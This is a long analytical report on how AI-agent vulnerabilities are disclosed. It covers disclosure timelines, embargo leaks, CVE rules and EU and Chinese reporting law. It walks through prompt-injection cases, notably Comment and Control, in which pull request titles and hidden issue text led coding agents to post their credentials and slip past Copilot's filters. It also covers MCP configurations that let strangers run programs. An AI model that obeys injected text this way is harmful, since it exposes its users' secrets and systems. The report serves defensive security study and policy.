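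The median of the six known intervals is 113 days, but this is not a reliable estimate of the usual wait for an agent flaw because it depends on which flaws are counted. Without OpenClaw, the median is 122 days. A few dozen more OpenClaw flaws handled like the one in January would lower the overall median to under a week.

A case can enter such a table only if somebody published it. If Ben gives up because nobody answers, or accepts a bounty that requires him to stay silent, his case has no date for the last column. Flaws at the companies where Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel may also be missing, since a finder may never report them privately.

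Any collection of recent disclosures also makes the process look faster than it is, because the slow cases are not yet public. If two finders reported flaws on 1 November 2026, and one vendor agreed to publication after two weeks and the other after six months, only the two-week case would be visible in early December. The error shrinks only as the slow cases are published.

Finders also record dates more carefully when they have a grievance. Mindgard's timeline has 19 entries and Rehberger records each unanswered message to OpenHands, while Oasis and depthfirst, who were both pleased with OpenClaw, don't say when they reported their findings. Finders have little reason to write a timeline when a vendor answers politely and fixes the flaw in six weeks. Nearly all of these timelines come from finders rather than vendors. Cursor has apologised for its silence but has not explained what its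 engineers were doing between January and July.

Some important cases are hard to fit into one row because they involve several vendors with different dates. For example, Aonan Guan's Comment and Control was first reported to Anthropic in October 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. It became public in April 2026, when OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* covered it. OX Security's report on MCP came out the same month, on April 15 according to PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*.

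### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

AI companies now send vulnerability reports as well as receiving them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use the company's Mythos model to look for flaws. Six weeks after the project started, they had found more than 23,000 possible vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. People had confirmed more than 1,500 of the serious ones, and maintainers had patched almost 100 of those.

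Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the timetable for disclosing flaws that Claude finds. Until the end of 2026, vendors have 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details when a patch comes out or after a fixed period, whichever is sooner. The period is 30 days for flaws of critical or high severity and 45 days for others. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a vendor that is making progress and asks for them. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.

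If Anthropic reports a critical flaw to a small open-source project on 11 January 2027, disclosure is due on 10 February, or on 24 February with the extension. Under the old deadline, it would have been due on 11 April. If the maintainer doesn't reply by 26 January, 15 days after the report, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the disclosure deadline stays the same.

If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but would normally withhold the full technical details for 30 days, until 19 February, so that people have time to install the patch. OpenClaw users had no such interval with ClawJacked. The 30 days start only when a patch is released, so it is unclear how much Anthropic would reveal about a flaw that is still unpatched at its deadline.

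The date also depends on the maintainer's view of the flaw's severity, which Anthropic generally accepts unless, for example, it has evidence of attacks. If the maintainer rated the flaw as medium, the date would move from 10 to 25 February, a day more than the extension would give. Most maintainers will rate flaws honestly, but the rule gives them more time if they choose a lower rating.

Anthropic is presumably hurrying because attackers have become faster. The median time between a flaw's CVE publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web. That figure covers only exploited flaws and counts from publication, so it supports patching quickly more than publishing quickly. The double discovery in OpenClaw is a better argument for publishing quickly, because it shows how soon someone else can find a flaw that is still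 secret.

Maintainers can fairly complain, however, that they receive too many reports to fix quickly. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reports that vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. Around three quarters contained something that needed attention, Craig-Wood told other developers in a comment that appears in Willison's *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*. If that pace continued and every finder allowed 30 days, Craig-Wood would have to deal with about one such report every day.

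Anthropic has tried to allow for this. It says that a person generally reviews each report before it goes out, that it includes a suggested patch where it can, and that it won't send one project a large batch without first trying to agree on a pace. These rules are sensible, but they cover only Anthropic's reports. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) introduces an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments and industry to invest in automated repair. That would help with reports from everyone.

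The new timetable does not generally cover reports that outsiders make about Claude. If Ben finds a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's separate policy for outside researchers applies, which asks finders to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline for Anthropic to give it. Anthropic will publish a small project's unrepaired flaw after about a month, but it has not promised that Ben can do the same with a flaw in Claude Code.

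### When a secret gets out early

An embargo also has to hold until the deadline, and it can fail at any point before then. In October 2026 one failed at PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. A secret could get out the same way with any widely used product, including an AI agent.

The security company Wiz reported its findings to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged them four weeks later and planned to release fixes for two serious flaws on 22 October. According to the PHP Foundation's account, which Willison quotes, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media on the afternoon of 20 October, along with the wrong release time and the wrong severity score (10.0 instead of 9.2). No technical details had leaked, but PHP moved its announcement up to that evening and its release to the next day.

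About half an hour after the announcement, Calif, another company that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people build their own attacks. Attacks were already circulating the night before PHP released the fixes.

A flaw can leak without anyone acting in bad faith. If twenty organisations know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰). A flaw in one company's assistant may involve only Ben and the vendor, but a flaw in MCP could involve dozens of companies that build on it. Warning a company early lets it prepare a fix but also adds to the risk of a leak.

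Finding an undisclosed flaw also takes less leaked information than it used to. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw probes aimed at a flaw about ten minutes after a proposed fix became public. He then showed that a coding agent could find the flaw from a slight hint. Open-source projects often discuss fixes in public, as OpenClaw did when it merged Ethiack's fix, so their embargoes may in practice end with the first draft of a fix.

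### Is it worth keeping an injection secret?

Embargoes and deadlines make sense if the vendor can fix the flaw before they end. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury doubts that vendors can do this for prompt injections. He would treat each one like a new computer virus, which nobody reports privately to Microsoft or Apple. Defenders publish the virus's hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that everyone can block it, but they don't consider the problem fixed just because one hash is on a list.

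When a vendor blocks one wording of an attack, another usually turns up, often the same day. Bargury therefore argues that private reporting misleads users twice. They don't hear about the attack while it works, and afterwards they hear that the vendor has fixed it. Bargury thinks a successful injection shows how much risk the vendor chose to accept when it made the agent so powerful. Customers need to see this to decide whether they want the agent, and vendors need public criticism to make them think twice about the next feature.

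A hash lets defenders recognise a virus without giving anyone a copy of it, but hashes would stop almost no prompt injections. An injection is only text, and changing a single letter changes its hash. Defenders would need the wording itself, and once that is public, anyone can paste it into a web page.

A partial fix has some value here. If the vendor blocks Ben's sentence before he publishes it, people who merely copy it will fail, although anyone willing to experiment will still succeed. The delay can also give the vendor time for a better repair, such as having the assistant ask Ana first. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) quotes a participant in a May 2026 mailing-list discussion who argued more generally that private reports let maintainers work to their own timetable, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers.

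How useful the delay is depends on what the vendor does with it. All-Hands AI, which makes OpenHands, had 149 days to stop its agent from loading images from untrusted sources. That fix would have closed the leak regardless of what the prompt injection said, so Rehberger was right to report the flaw privately. Bargury, who supports private reports about an agent's design, would presumably agree. But All-Hands AI had not fixed the flaw by the end of that period, and its users had gone five months without a warning.

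Ben can ask the vendor what it plans to change. If it plans to add a confirmation step that will take six weeks to build, he has a good reason to wait six weeks. If it plans to filter out his sentence, he might give it a few days to install the filter and then warn people like Ana, without publishing the sentence, that hidden text on a web page can still get their calendars sent to a stranger.

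## Why do some confirmed flaws get no public notice?

A vendor can confirm a flaw and pay the person who found it without ever telling its customers. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub all did this with one type of attack over the winter of 2025–26. Their customers could not read about it until Aonan Guan, who found it, published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) on 15 April.

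### Comment and Control

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a software project to report a problem or ask for something, or a pull request to propose a change to the code. Many projects now have an AI agent read these submissions. The agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs, and often has access to credentials, such as the key to which the model's use is billed and a token for changing the project.

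Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Its code copied the title of each pull request straight into the model's instructions. The agent could also run shell commands in the environment that held its credentials. A stranger could therefore write a title that made the agent collect the credentials and post them in its review. Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to make Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues, publish its own key.

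GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. GitHub filtered credentials out of the agent's environment, scanned its work for leaked ones and restricted which sites it could contact. Guan got past all three defences. The attack needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person wouldn't have seen the instructions, just as Ana didn't see the ones on the museum's page, because they were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

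The name Comment and Control plays on "command and control", the servers through which criminals direct hijacked computers. Here the attacker needs no such server, because they send the instructions and receive the credentials through GitHub.

Nobody knows how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so the attack on Anthropic's agent worked only on projects that had loosened this setting. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't count them, and reports no thefts by criminals.

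### How the three vendors responded

| Agent | Dates | Payment | Vendor's response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Reported October 2025, paid November | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | The agent could still run other commands |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Resolved October–November 2025 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | The agent kept the same tools |
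| Copilot agent (GitHub) | Reported February 2026, paid March | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring restrictions | The design stayed the same |

The dates for Google's resolution and the report to GitHub come from VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

Guan's first report to Anthropic showed only that a stranger could run harmless commands. Anthropic asked whether the same method could reach access tokens or its API key, and Guan showed that it could. Anthropic then raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, according to a Register report reproduced by ThreatCluster. Anthropic also told Guan that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In new documentation, it advised people to use the agent only on pull requests they trusted, and to have a maintainer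 approve outsiders' contributions before the agent ran.

GitHub closed the report at first, calling the problem a known issue that its staff could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built one of its filters to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

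In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan considers Google's and Anthropic's fixes weak. Google's extra instructions leave the agent able to do everything it could before. Anthropic's fix removes one command instead of limiting the agent to the few it needs, so the attack should still work in a modified form. Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, so this is an expert's prediction, but it is plausible because the agent still had the credentials and other ways to read them.

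When Guan published, none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or obtained a CVE identifier for the flaw. None of them answered The Register's questions about it.

### The users who keep an old version

Guan told The Register that some users were certainly "pinned to a vulnerable version". Suppose Ben, who studies security, also maintains a small open-source program. In September 2025 he added Claude Code Security Review to it, gave the agent an API key and let it review pull requests from strangers. He also pinned the agent, meaning he set it to stay on one exact version until he changes the setting.

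GitHub recommends pinning because a pinned project keeps running the version its owner chose, even if an attacker takes over the agent's code and adds something malicious. But pinning also kept Anthropic's November changes from reaching Ben. He would have received them automatically if his settings had always fetched the latest version.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that vulnerability scanners won't flag a version like Ben's without a CVE number, and security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. Ben could read every change to the agent's code, but few people do this for all the software they use.

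An advisory would have helped Ben more than the fix did. The new version blocked only one command, so installing it would have left him with much of the danger. He could have learned from an advisory how to reduce the danger without changing versions, by approving outsiders' contributions himself, removing the agent's shell access and replacing any key that a stranger might have seen.

### Who could have issued a number?

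Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that there were 502 CVE numbering authorities at the end of March 2026. Google and GitHub were among them, and GitHub also assigns numbers to open-source projects that request them through its site. Anthropic was not yet an authority, but it could have requested a number from one. Other flaws in Claude Code already had numbers.

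The CVE Program recommends numbering and publishing a vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or that requires someone other than the vendor to act. Guan's finding seems to meet both conditions, since Anthropic rated it critical and Ben had to change his settings. However, this is only a recommendation, and a vendor that is an authority is the one that applies it to its own products.

The rules also forbid an authority from numbering a flaw that it doesn't intend to publish, unless the flaw is already public or somebody else is expected to publish it. This keeps the catalogue free of entries that nobody can look up, but it means that withholding a number can be the correct procedure once a vendor has decided to say nothing.

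A finder who disagrees before publication must use the program's dispute process. Once the flaw is public, a request for a number that is refused or goes unanswered for 72 hours passes to the supervising body, which must have any number assigned within another 72 hours. Guan, or anyone else, could therefore have forced a decision within about a week of 15 April. Guan's post criticises the vendors' repairs but doesn't mention such a request, so the vendors are not solely to blame for any number still missing in May.

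AI companies can more easily publicise a flaw they find in another supplier's product. A CVE Program pilot lets them assign the flaw a CVE number and publish the entry after 72 hours, provided that the supplier is not a numbering authority and no other authority has acted. Ben can't do this with a flaw in an AI company's product.

### Reasons for saying nothing

The three vendors haven't publicly explained why they issued no advisory. Their replies to Guan and their handling of other flaws suggest several possible reasons, which can be tested on Ben and his September 2025 version.

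The best reason for giving no public notice applies to agents that run only on the vendor's servers, where one repair reaches every customer. It could apply to the Copilot agent, which runs on GitHub's infrastructure, once GitHub has a repair to make. It doesn't apply to Ben, who chooses which version he runs.

Even a complete fix on the vendor's servers doesn't undo the theft of a credential. In the Codex case, customers could have learned from a notice in December which GitHub tokens to replace and which weeks of their logs to check, more than three months before they heard of the flaw. The CVE Program also forbids its numbering authorities to refuse a flaw a CVE number solely because the affected product is a cloud service.

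GitHub's reason was that the behaviour was a known limitation. In another press report reproduced by ThreatCluster, a journalist complains that AI vendors often respond this way, calling a flaw "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk" and perhaps adding a paragraph to the documentation. But most of GitHub's customers didn't know about the limitation. Customers need a warning more when a vendor can't fix a weakness soon, because they can protect themselves only by changing how they use the product.

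Anthropic did warn clearly in its documentation that the agent was not safe to use on strangers' pull requests, and someone who installed it in December could have read this. Ben read the documentation in September, before the warning was there, and had no reason to read it again.

One fair objection to giving a limitation of this kind a CVE number is that the entry might have to list every version as affected. Scanners would then raise an alarm that no update could clear, and security teams soon learn to ignore such alarms. The objection doesn't apply to an advisory, which Anthropic could have used to announce its new warning to existing users without a CVE number.

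A vendor may also stay silent because its own staff found the flaw first. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a later dispute over silently fixed flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic closed a report from Guan as a duplicate and gave the flaw no CVE number because it had already found the flaw and shipped a fix three days before the report arrived. Calling a report a duplicate is a fair way to decide who gets a bounty, but old versions have the same flaw no matter who found it.

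When the code is open, a silent fix can leave old versions in more danger than before, because anyone can read the change and work out what it repairs. Somebody apparently did this within minutes at OCaml. Attackers can then learn about the flaw in Ben's version from the vendor's own code, even though nobody has told Ben about it.

Vendors can't announce every bug that their staff fix, and users would stop reading the announcements if they did. The CVE Program reasonably recommends that vendors announce a bug when people who keep the old version have to do something to stay safe. Vendors don't need to announce a bug that existed only on their own test machines.

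Vendors may also stay quiet to protect a product's reputation. None of the three vendors has given this reason, and outsiders can't prove it, but the incentive is obvious. OpenClaw's long public list of flaws makes it look worse than a rival that discloses less. Press coverage can also attach a well-known name to somebody else's flaw. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on MCP, the open standard that Anthropic introduced. Some of that software came from Amazon Web Services, and the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems, but the headline names only Anthropic. The article appeared six days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

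Keeping quiet about a flaw to protect a product's reputation doesn't help Ben. It may not help the vendor for long either, because a finder who is unhappy with the silence can publish. The headlines in April 2026 were as much about the vendors' silence as about the flaw.

Keeping a flaw private protects users most when there is no fix yet. Alt Security told Matthews that vendors had released fixes for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none. Publishing details of those flaws would help attackers before users could install a fix.

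This reason stops applying once the vendor has made its planned changes. Anthropic had updated its documentation by the end of November 2025, but more than four months passed before Guan's post. Anthropic allows other vendors less time. Its 90-day limit for them would have made Guan's October report public by the end of January 2026, and the 30-day limit announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) would have made it public by the end of November 2025.

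### Two CVE numbers in August

On 5 August 2026, researchers from the security company Novee presented similar attacks at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. They had tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub projects with the default settings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single issue from a stranger could be enough to start an attack. The researchers ran code on vendor-managed machines and stole credentials. An attacker could have gone on to tamper with software that other people download.

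This time the flaws got more public notice. Anthropic released several patches while the researchers were still reporting their findings to it, and the flaw eventually became CVE-2026-54316. Google rated the Gemini CLI flaw 10.0, the maximum, and it became CVE-2026-12537. Google also changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present, even though this could break some customers' set-ups.

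PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists the affected versions as Claude Code before 2.1.163, Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and Google's GitHub action for Gemini CLI before 0.1.22. Someone who has pinned a version of one of these products can check it against the list in a minute, and a scanner can do so automatically. Ben couldn't make this check in April because he had no version numbers to compare.

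OpenAI's response was closer to the ones Guan had received. It separated the stages of its own automated jobs so that one stage could no longer plant instructions for the next. It also stated in its documentation that the file carrying those instructions was untrusted. Underhill gives no CVE number for Codex. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar jobs might still be vulnerable, and those organisations would have to find the new documentation themselves.

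Anthropic and Google may have changed their policy between April and August, but the flaws were also different. Gemini CLI could run commands from a project's file before its sandbox had started, and Claude Code could leak data through a website that it had permission to visit. Each product had a specific fault that a new version repaired. A CVE entry suits that kind of fault much better than it suits an attack in which the wording of a pull request title makes a model misbehave.

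Anthropic may not have accepted everything that researchers presented at the conference. The Korean news report *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026) describes two flaws that let outsiders run code through Claude Code and says that Anthropic's answer was "as designed". Anthropic may have treated one part of the attack as a vulnerability and another as intended behaviour.

On 28 July, eight days before the Black Hat talk, Anthropic also became a numbering authority for the software and services it develops, maintains or distributes, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). It can now assign numbers to flaws in its own products without asking anyone else. It also decides first on outsiders' requests about those products, so the new status will help users only if Anthropic uses it.

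Anthropic has since hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as Head of Vulnerability Disclosure and Security Community, according to SecurityWeek. Cerkovnik previously led vulnerability coordination at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the CVE Program. On 14 April, the day before Guan published, Cerkovnik told a conference that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Cerkovnik could persuade Anthropic to announce more of its own fixes, but the appointment doesn't commit the company to doing so.

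### OpenClaw's advisories without CVE numbers

OpenClaw's maintainers publish hundreds of advisories, but many have no CVE number. CertiK's review covered more than 280 advisories but only about 100 CVE numbers.

Most of this gap comes from how GitHub works. A project's maintainers can publish an advisory there themselves, and GitHub automatically gives it an identifier beginning with GHSA. A CVE number requires a separate request, which someone at a numbering authority has to check. At four or five advisories a day, the maintainers of a free project could easily put off that request or leave it to the finder. Even ClawJacked did not get a CVE number for three weeks.

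The maintainers also cannot save much work by grouping similar flaws. On a plain reading, the CVE Program's rules would require thirteen CVE numbers for the mistake about display names, because each adapter needed its own fix.

A missing CVE number matters less for OpenClaw than it did for Ben, because an OpenClaw owner can look up the advisory to see which versions are affected, and scanners that use GitHub's advisories or the OSV database can find it too. But tools and policies that rely on CVE numbers will miss it. Many organisations decide what to patch first using CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. CISA adds only flaws with a CVE number, so an OpenClaw flaw without one can't be listed even if criminals are exploiting it.

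### What the law requires vendors to report

Governments have begun to take some of these decisions away from vendors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in Europe, and its reporting requirements took effect on 11 September 2026. China has had rules on reporting and publishing vulnerabilities since September 2021.

| Rules | What starts the duty | Whom the vendor must tell | Does this include the public? |
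|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since 11 September 2026 | An attacker exploits a flaw in the product, or a severe security incident affects it | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as well as affected users | Not automatically |
| EU, from 11 December 2027 | The vendor releases a security update | Everyone | Yes, with a delay in justified cases |
| China, since 1 September 2021 | The vendor learns of a flaw in its product | The industry ministry, and users who need to act | No |

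Under the EU's current rules, a vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. It must also inform affected users, or all users where appropriate, and tell them about any steps they need to take to protect themselves. If the vendor is slow to inform users, the authorities can do so instead. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

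Even if these rules had been in force in November 2025, they would not have helped Ben, because a vendor could still have legally stayed silent. The duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, and the law's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith research. Guan was a researcher, and no one had reported an attack by criminals.

The rules that apply from December 2027 come much closer to prohibiting silent fixes. Once a security update is available, the vendor will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. The vendor may delay if publishing immediately would be more dangerous than waiting, but only until users have had a chance to install the update.

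This duty applies to vulnerabilities that the vendor has fixed, so a vendor could still avoid it by calling a behaviour a known limitation and changing only the documentation. The vendor could then argue that it has fixed nothing and has nothing to publish. Regulators may not accept that argument, since the law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Until a regulator or court decides such a case, vendors have some reason to document a flaw rather than patch it.

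The law also doesn't cover every agent. It applies to products that vendors supply commercially in the EU, and to online services mainly when such a product depends on them, so an agent that runs entirely on its vendor's servers may fall outside it. Free projects that nobody runs as a business are largely exempt, and foundations that support open-source software have lighter duties.

China requires reports much earlier. A vendor operating there must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry passes the report to the national computer emergency team and to a centre under the police ministry. If users need to install an update or take other precautions, the vendor must promptly tell them about the risk and the remedy. As written, the rules would have entitled Ben to a warning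 in November 2025 if they had applied to Anthropic's agent.

But China also generally bars people who find flaws from publishing them before the vendor has a remedy. If they think they need to publish sooner, they must first assess the matter with the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries. They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. A Chinese researcher could therefore report an unrepaired flaw to Anthropic, but could not warn American customers about it if Anthropic didn't reply.

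Under both systems, governments learn about flaws before the public does. In an open letter of October 2023, dozens of security specialists objected to this part of the EU's proposal, warning that a government could use unfixed flaws for spying and that a central collection of them would attract thieves. The final law lets a national response team delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries when there are good security reasons. A delay means fewer people know about the flaw, but the risk remains at the first office to receive the report.

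## Who decides whether a behaviour is a flaw or a design choice?

The vendor is usually the first to decide whether a behaviour is a flaw or a design choice, just as it decides what its bug bounty excludes. If it considers the behaviour part of the design, it sees nothing to fix or announce. On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells software-security products, challenged such a decision about MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. OX blamed flaws in more than ten products on a design choice by Anthropic, which created MCP. Anthropic considered the behaviour expected.

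### How a local connection starts a program

An agent uses MCP to communicate with programs called servers, each of which gives it access to something such as a calendar or a database. It reaches some servers over the internet, while others run on the same computer. The agent exchanges text with these local servers through STDIO (standard input and output), a basic channel between programs. Before using a local server, the agent's software has to start it. The software reads a configuration entry that names a program and its start-up options, then has the operating system run that program.

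Most developers leave this step to MCP's official software kits, packages of ready-made code for ten programming languages. CSO Online's *RCE by design* explains that the kit runs whatever command it receives, with the permissions of the software that called it. If the program isn't an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the program has run.

Suppose Ben installs a calendar server on his own laptop and writes its configuration entry himself. He could already start any program on that laptop, so the entry gives him no new power. But suppose a company runs an agent-building tool on one of its computers, with a web form for adding MCP servers. If a stranger can open the form and name a different program, the company's computer will run it. An agent that can edit its own configuration creates a similar danger, because hidden text on a web page might cause it to add an entry.

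### Anthropic's answer

OX's researchers came across the behaviour in GPT Researcher, an open-source agent whose users could add their own local servers. They first suspected a component from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, but then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's kit, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author makes a tool for confining agents. LangChain answered that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, another popular kit, said the standard called for starting a program.

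Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic updated MCP's security policy to advise using STDIO with caution, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic has not made its own public statement, so outsiders know its reasoning mainly from the replies that OX chose to publish. In one reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic says that the user must first approve a change to a file. That is true of a coding tool such as Claude Code, which asks for approval before it edits its configuration, but not of the kits, which don't ask for approval.

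Other vendors said the commands ran inside a sandbox. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* accepts that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other customers' data, but points out that the attacker could still use the vendor's computers for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

### What OX showed and what it estimated

OX Security's best evidence is that it ran commands on six live services with paying customers. Its report *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes one of them, Letta AI, a platform for agents with long-term memory. Letta's website offered only remote connections, but its servers also accepted requests to start a local program and ran OX's command. Letta has since repaired its own service.

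OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* also lists ten flaws that OX found in named products. Three had a patch, one had only a new warning, and six had neither. The list gives the same CVE number for two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, although the advisory gives Jaaz its own. A security team that copied the number for Jaaz from the list would track the wrong product.

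OX calls its attack on the coding tool Windsurf "zero-click", but by its own account the victim first copies a prompt from the attacker's website. In its announcement, OX also says Cursor was open to zero-click attacks, but later says only Windsurf was. Cursor and the other coding tools needed the user's permission before changing their configuration.

| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
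|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Live services that ran OX's commands | OX's tests |
| 9 of 11 | Directories of MCP servers that accepted a harmless test entry | OX's tests |
| 915 | Installations of LangFlow, a tool for building agents, that anyone can reach online | Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
| 7,374 | Public servers that OX considers vulnerable | Shodan |
| Up to 200,000 | All vulnerable installations | An estimate; OX's articles give no method |
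| Over 150 million | Downloads of affected software | Apparently the sum for three packages |

OX's announcement, advisory and technical article don't explain how it arrived at 200,000. The flyingpenguin post, whose author had read the full report, also gives the number only as an estimate. VentureBeat says OX extrapolated it "from that ratio", but the only number before those words is the count of 7,000 public servers, which is not a ratio.

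If OX estimated the total number of vulnerable installations by scaling up from the 7,374 servers it found, it assumed that about one in 27 is reachable from the internet. The total would be about 74,000 if the share were one in ten, and about 737,000 if it were one in a hundred. In each case, a stranger could not directly reach most of the vulnerable installations.

Even the smaller figure probably reflects recognisable products more than successful attacks. OX wrote that its exploit allowed it "to take over thousands of public servers", but it presumably meant that it could have done so, since breaking into strangers' computers would be a crime and OX describes no such campaign. A search engine can identify a product from what it sends back, but often can't show whether the owner has made it safe. Another security company, Intruder, found just over 300 LangFlow installations online, only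 25 of which lacked a login. A login page may be little protection, because OX says that LangFlow gives any visitor a working session. Still, the gap between 300 and 915 shows how much such counts vary.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP services online on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the growth may reflect better scanning. Its figures can't confirm or refute OX's, because Censys counted servers that accept connections over the internet, while OX looked for software that starts local servers.

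The download figure is easier to reconstruct. The flyingpenguin post gives 73 million downloads for Anthropic's kit for the Python programming language, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. FastMCP depends on Anthropic's code, so one installation can add to both counts. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly. The sum shows that MCP is popular, but it doesn't measure how many people are in danger.

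OX Security was not always careful with its own estimate. Its *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a page that offers a summary to download, changes "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations to "200K+ exposed servers", which makes the maximum a minimum. Much of the trade press repeated the number.

### Should the kits change?

OX mainly argues that one change to the kits could protect thousands of projects. It reported the same kind of mistake to more than 30 of them, and expecting every developer to avoid it had clearly not worked. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers wrote. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, partly agrees. He says in *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) that the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol. But unless the protocol changes, the repairs have to happen in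 thousands of places, and he expects the mistakes to last for years.

Anthropic's own record gives OX some support. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examined 24 MCP flaws with CVE numbers from before March 2026 and traced 18 to missing input checks. Three critical flaws were in a server that Anthropic wrote to connect agents to Git, which developers use to track changes to code. If Anthropic's engineers can forget to check what an outsider sends, so can a hobbyist building a first agent.

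The opposing argument is that a local connection exists to start programs. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, points out that many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Git, for example, runs scripts called hooks from a certain folder, and nobody considers that a flaw. But in 2024, researchers found that a malicious project could put its own script in that folder while someone was downloading the project. That was a flaw because it let an outsider decide what ran. By this reasoning, the fault at Ana's employer is in the web form that gives strangers access.

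Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, is hardly more neutral than OX, but the distinction is sound. It also answers one of OX's complaints, because the kit can't check whether a program is an MCP server until the program is running. It has to check afterwards unless somebody has vetted the program in advance.

OX also overstated how far the danger spreads when it wrote that any developer building on MCP "unknowingly inherits this exposure". In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite checked an MCP server that works with the compliance program CISO Assistant and found that the problem could not arise there because the server never starts other programs.

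The CVE Program's rule for shared components also supports Anthropic's classification. A developer can use the kit safely by hard-coding the command, so each product that passes on a stranger's command gets its own CVE number, as happened in April. But the rule only covers how to count flaws, and Anthropic could still make the kit harder to misuse.

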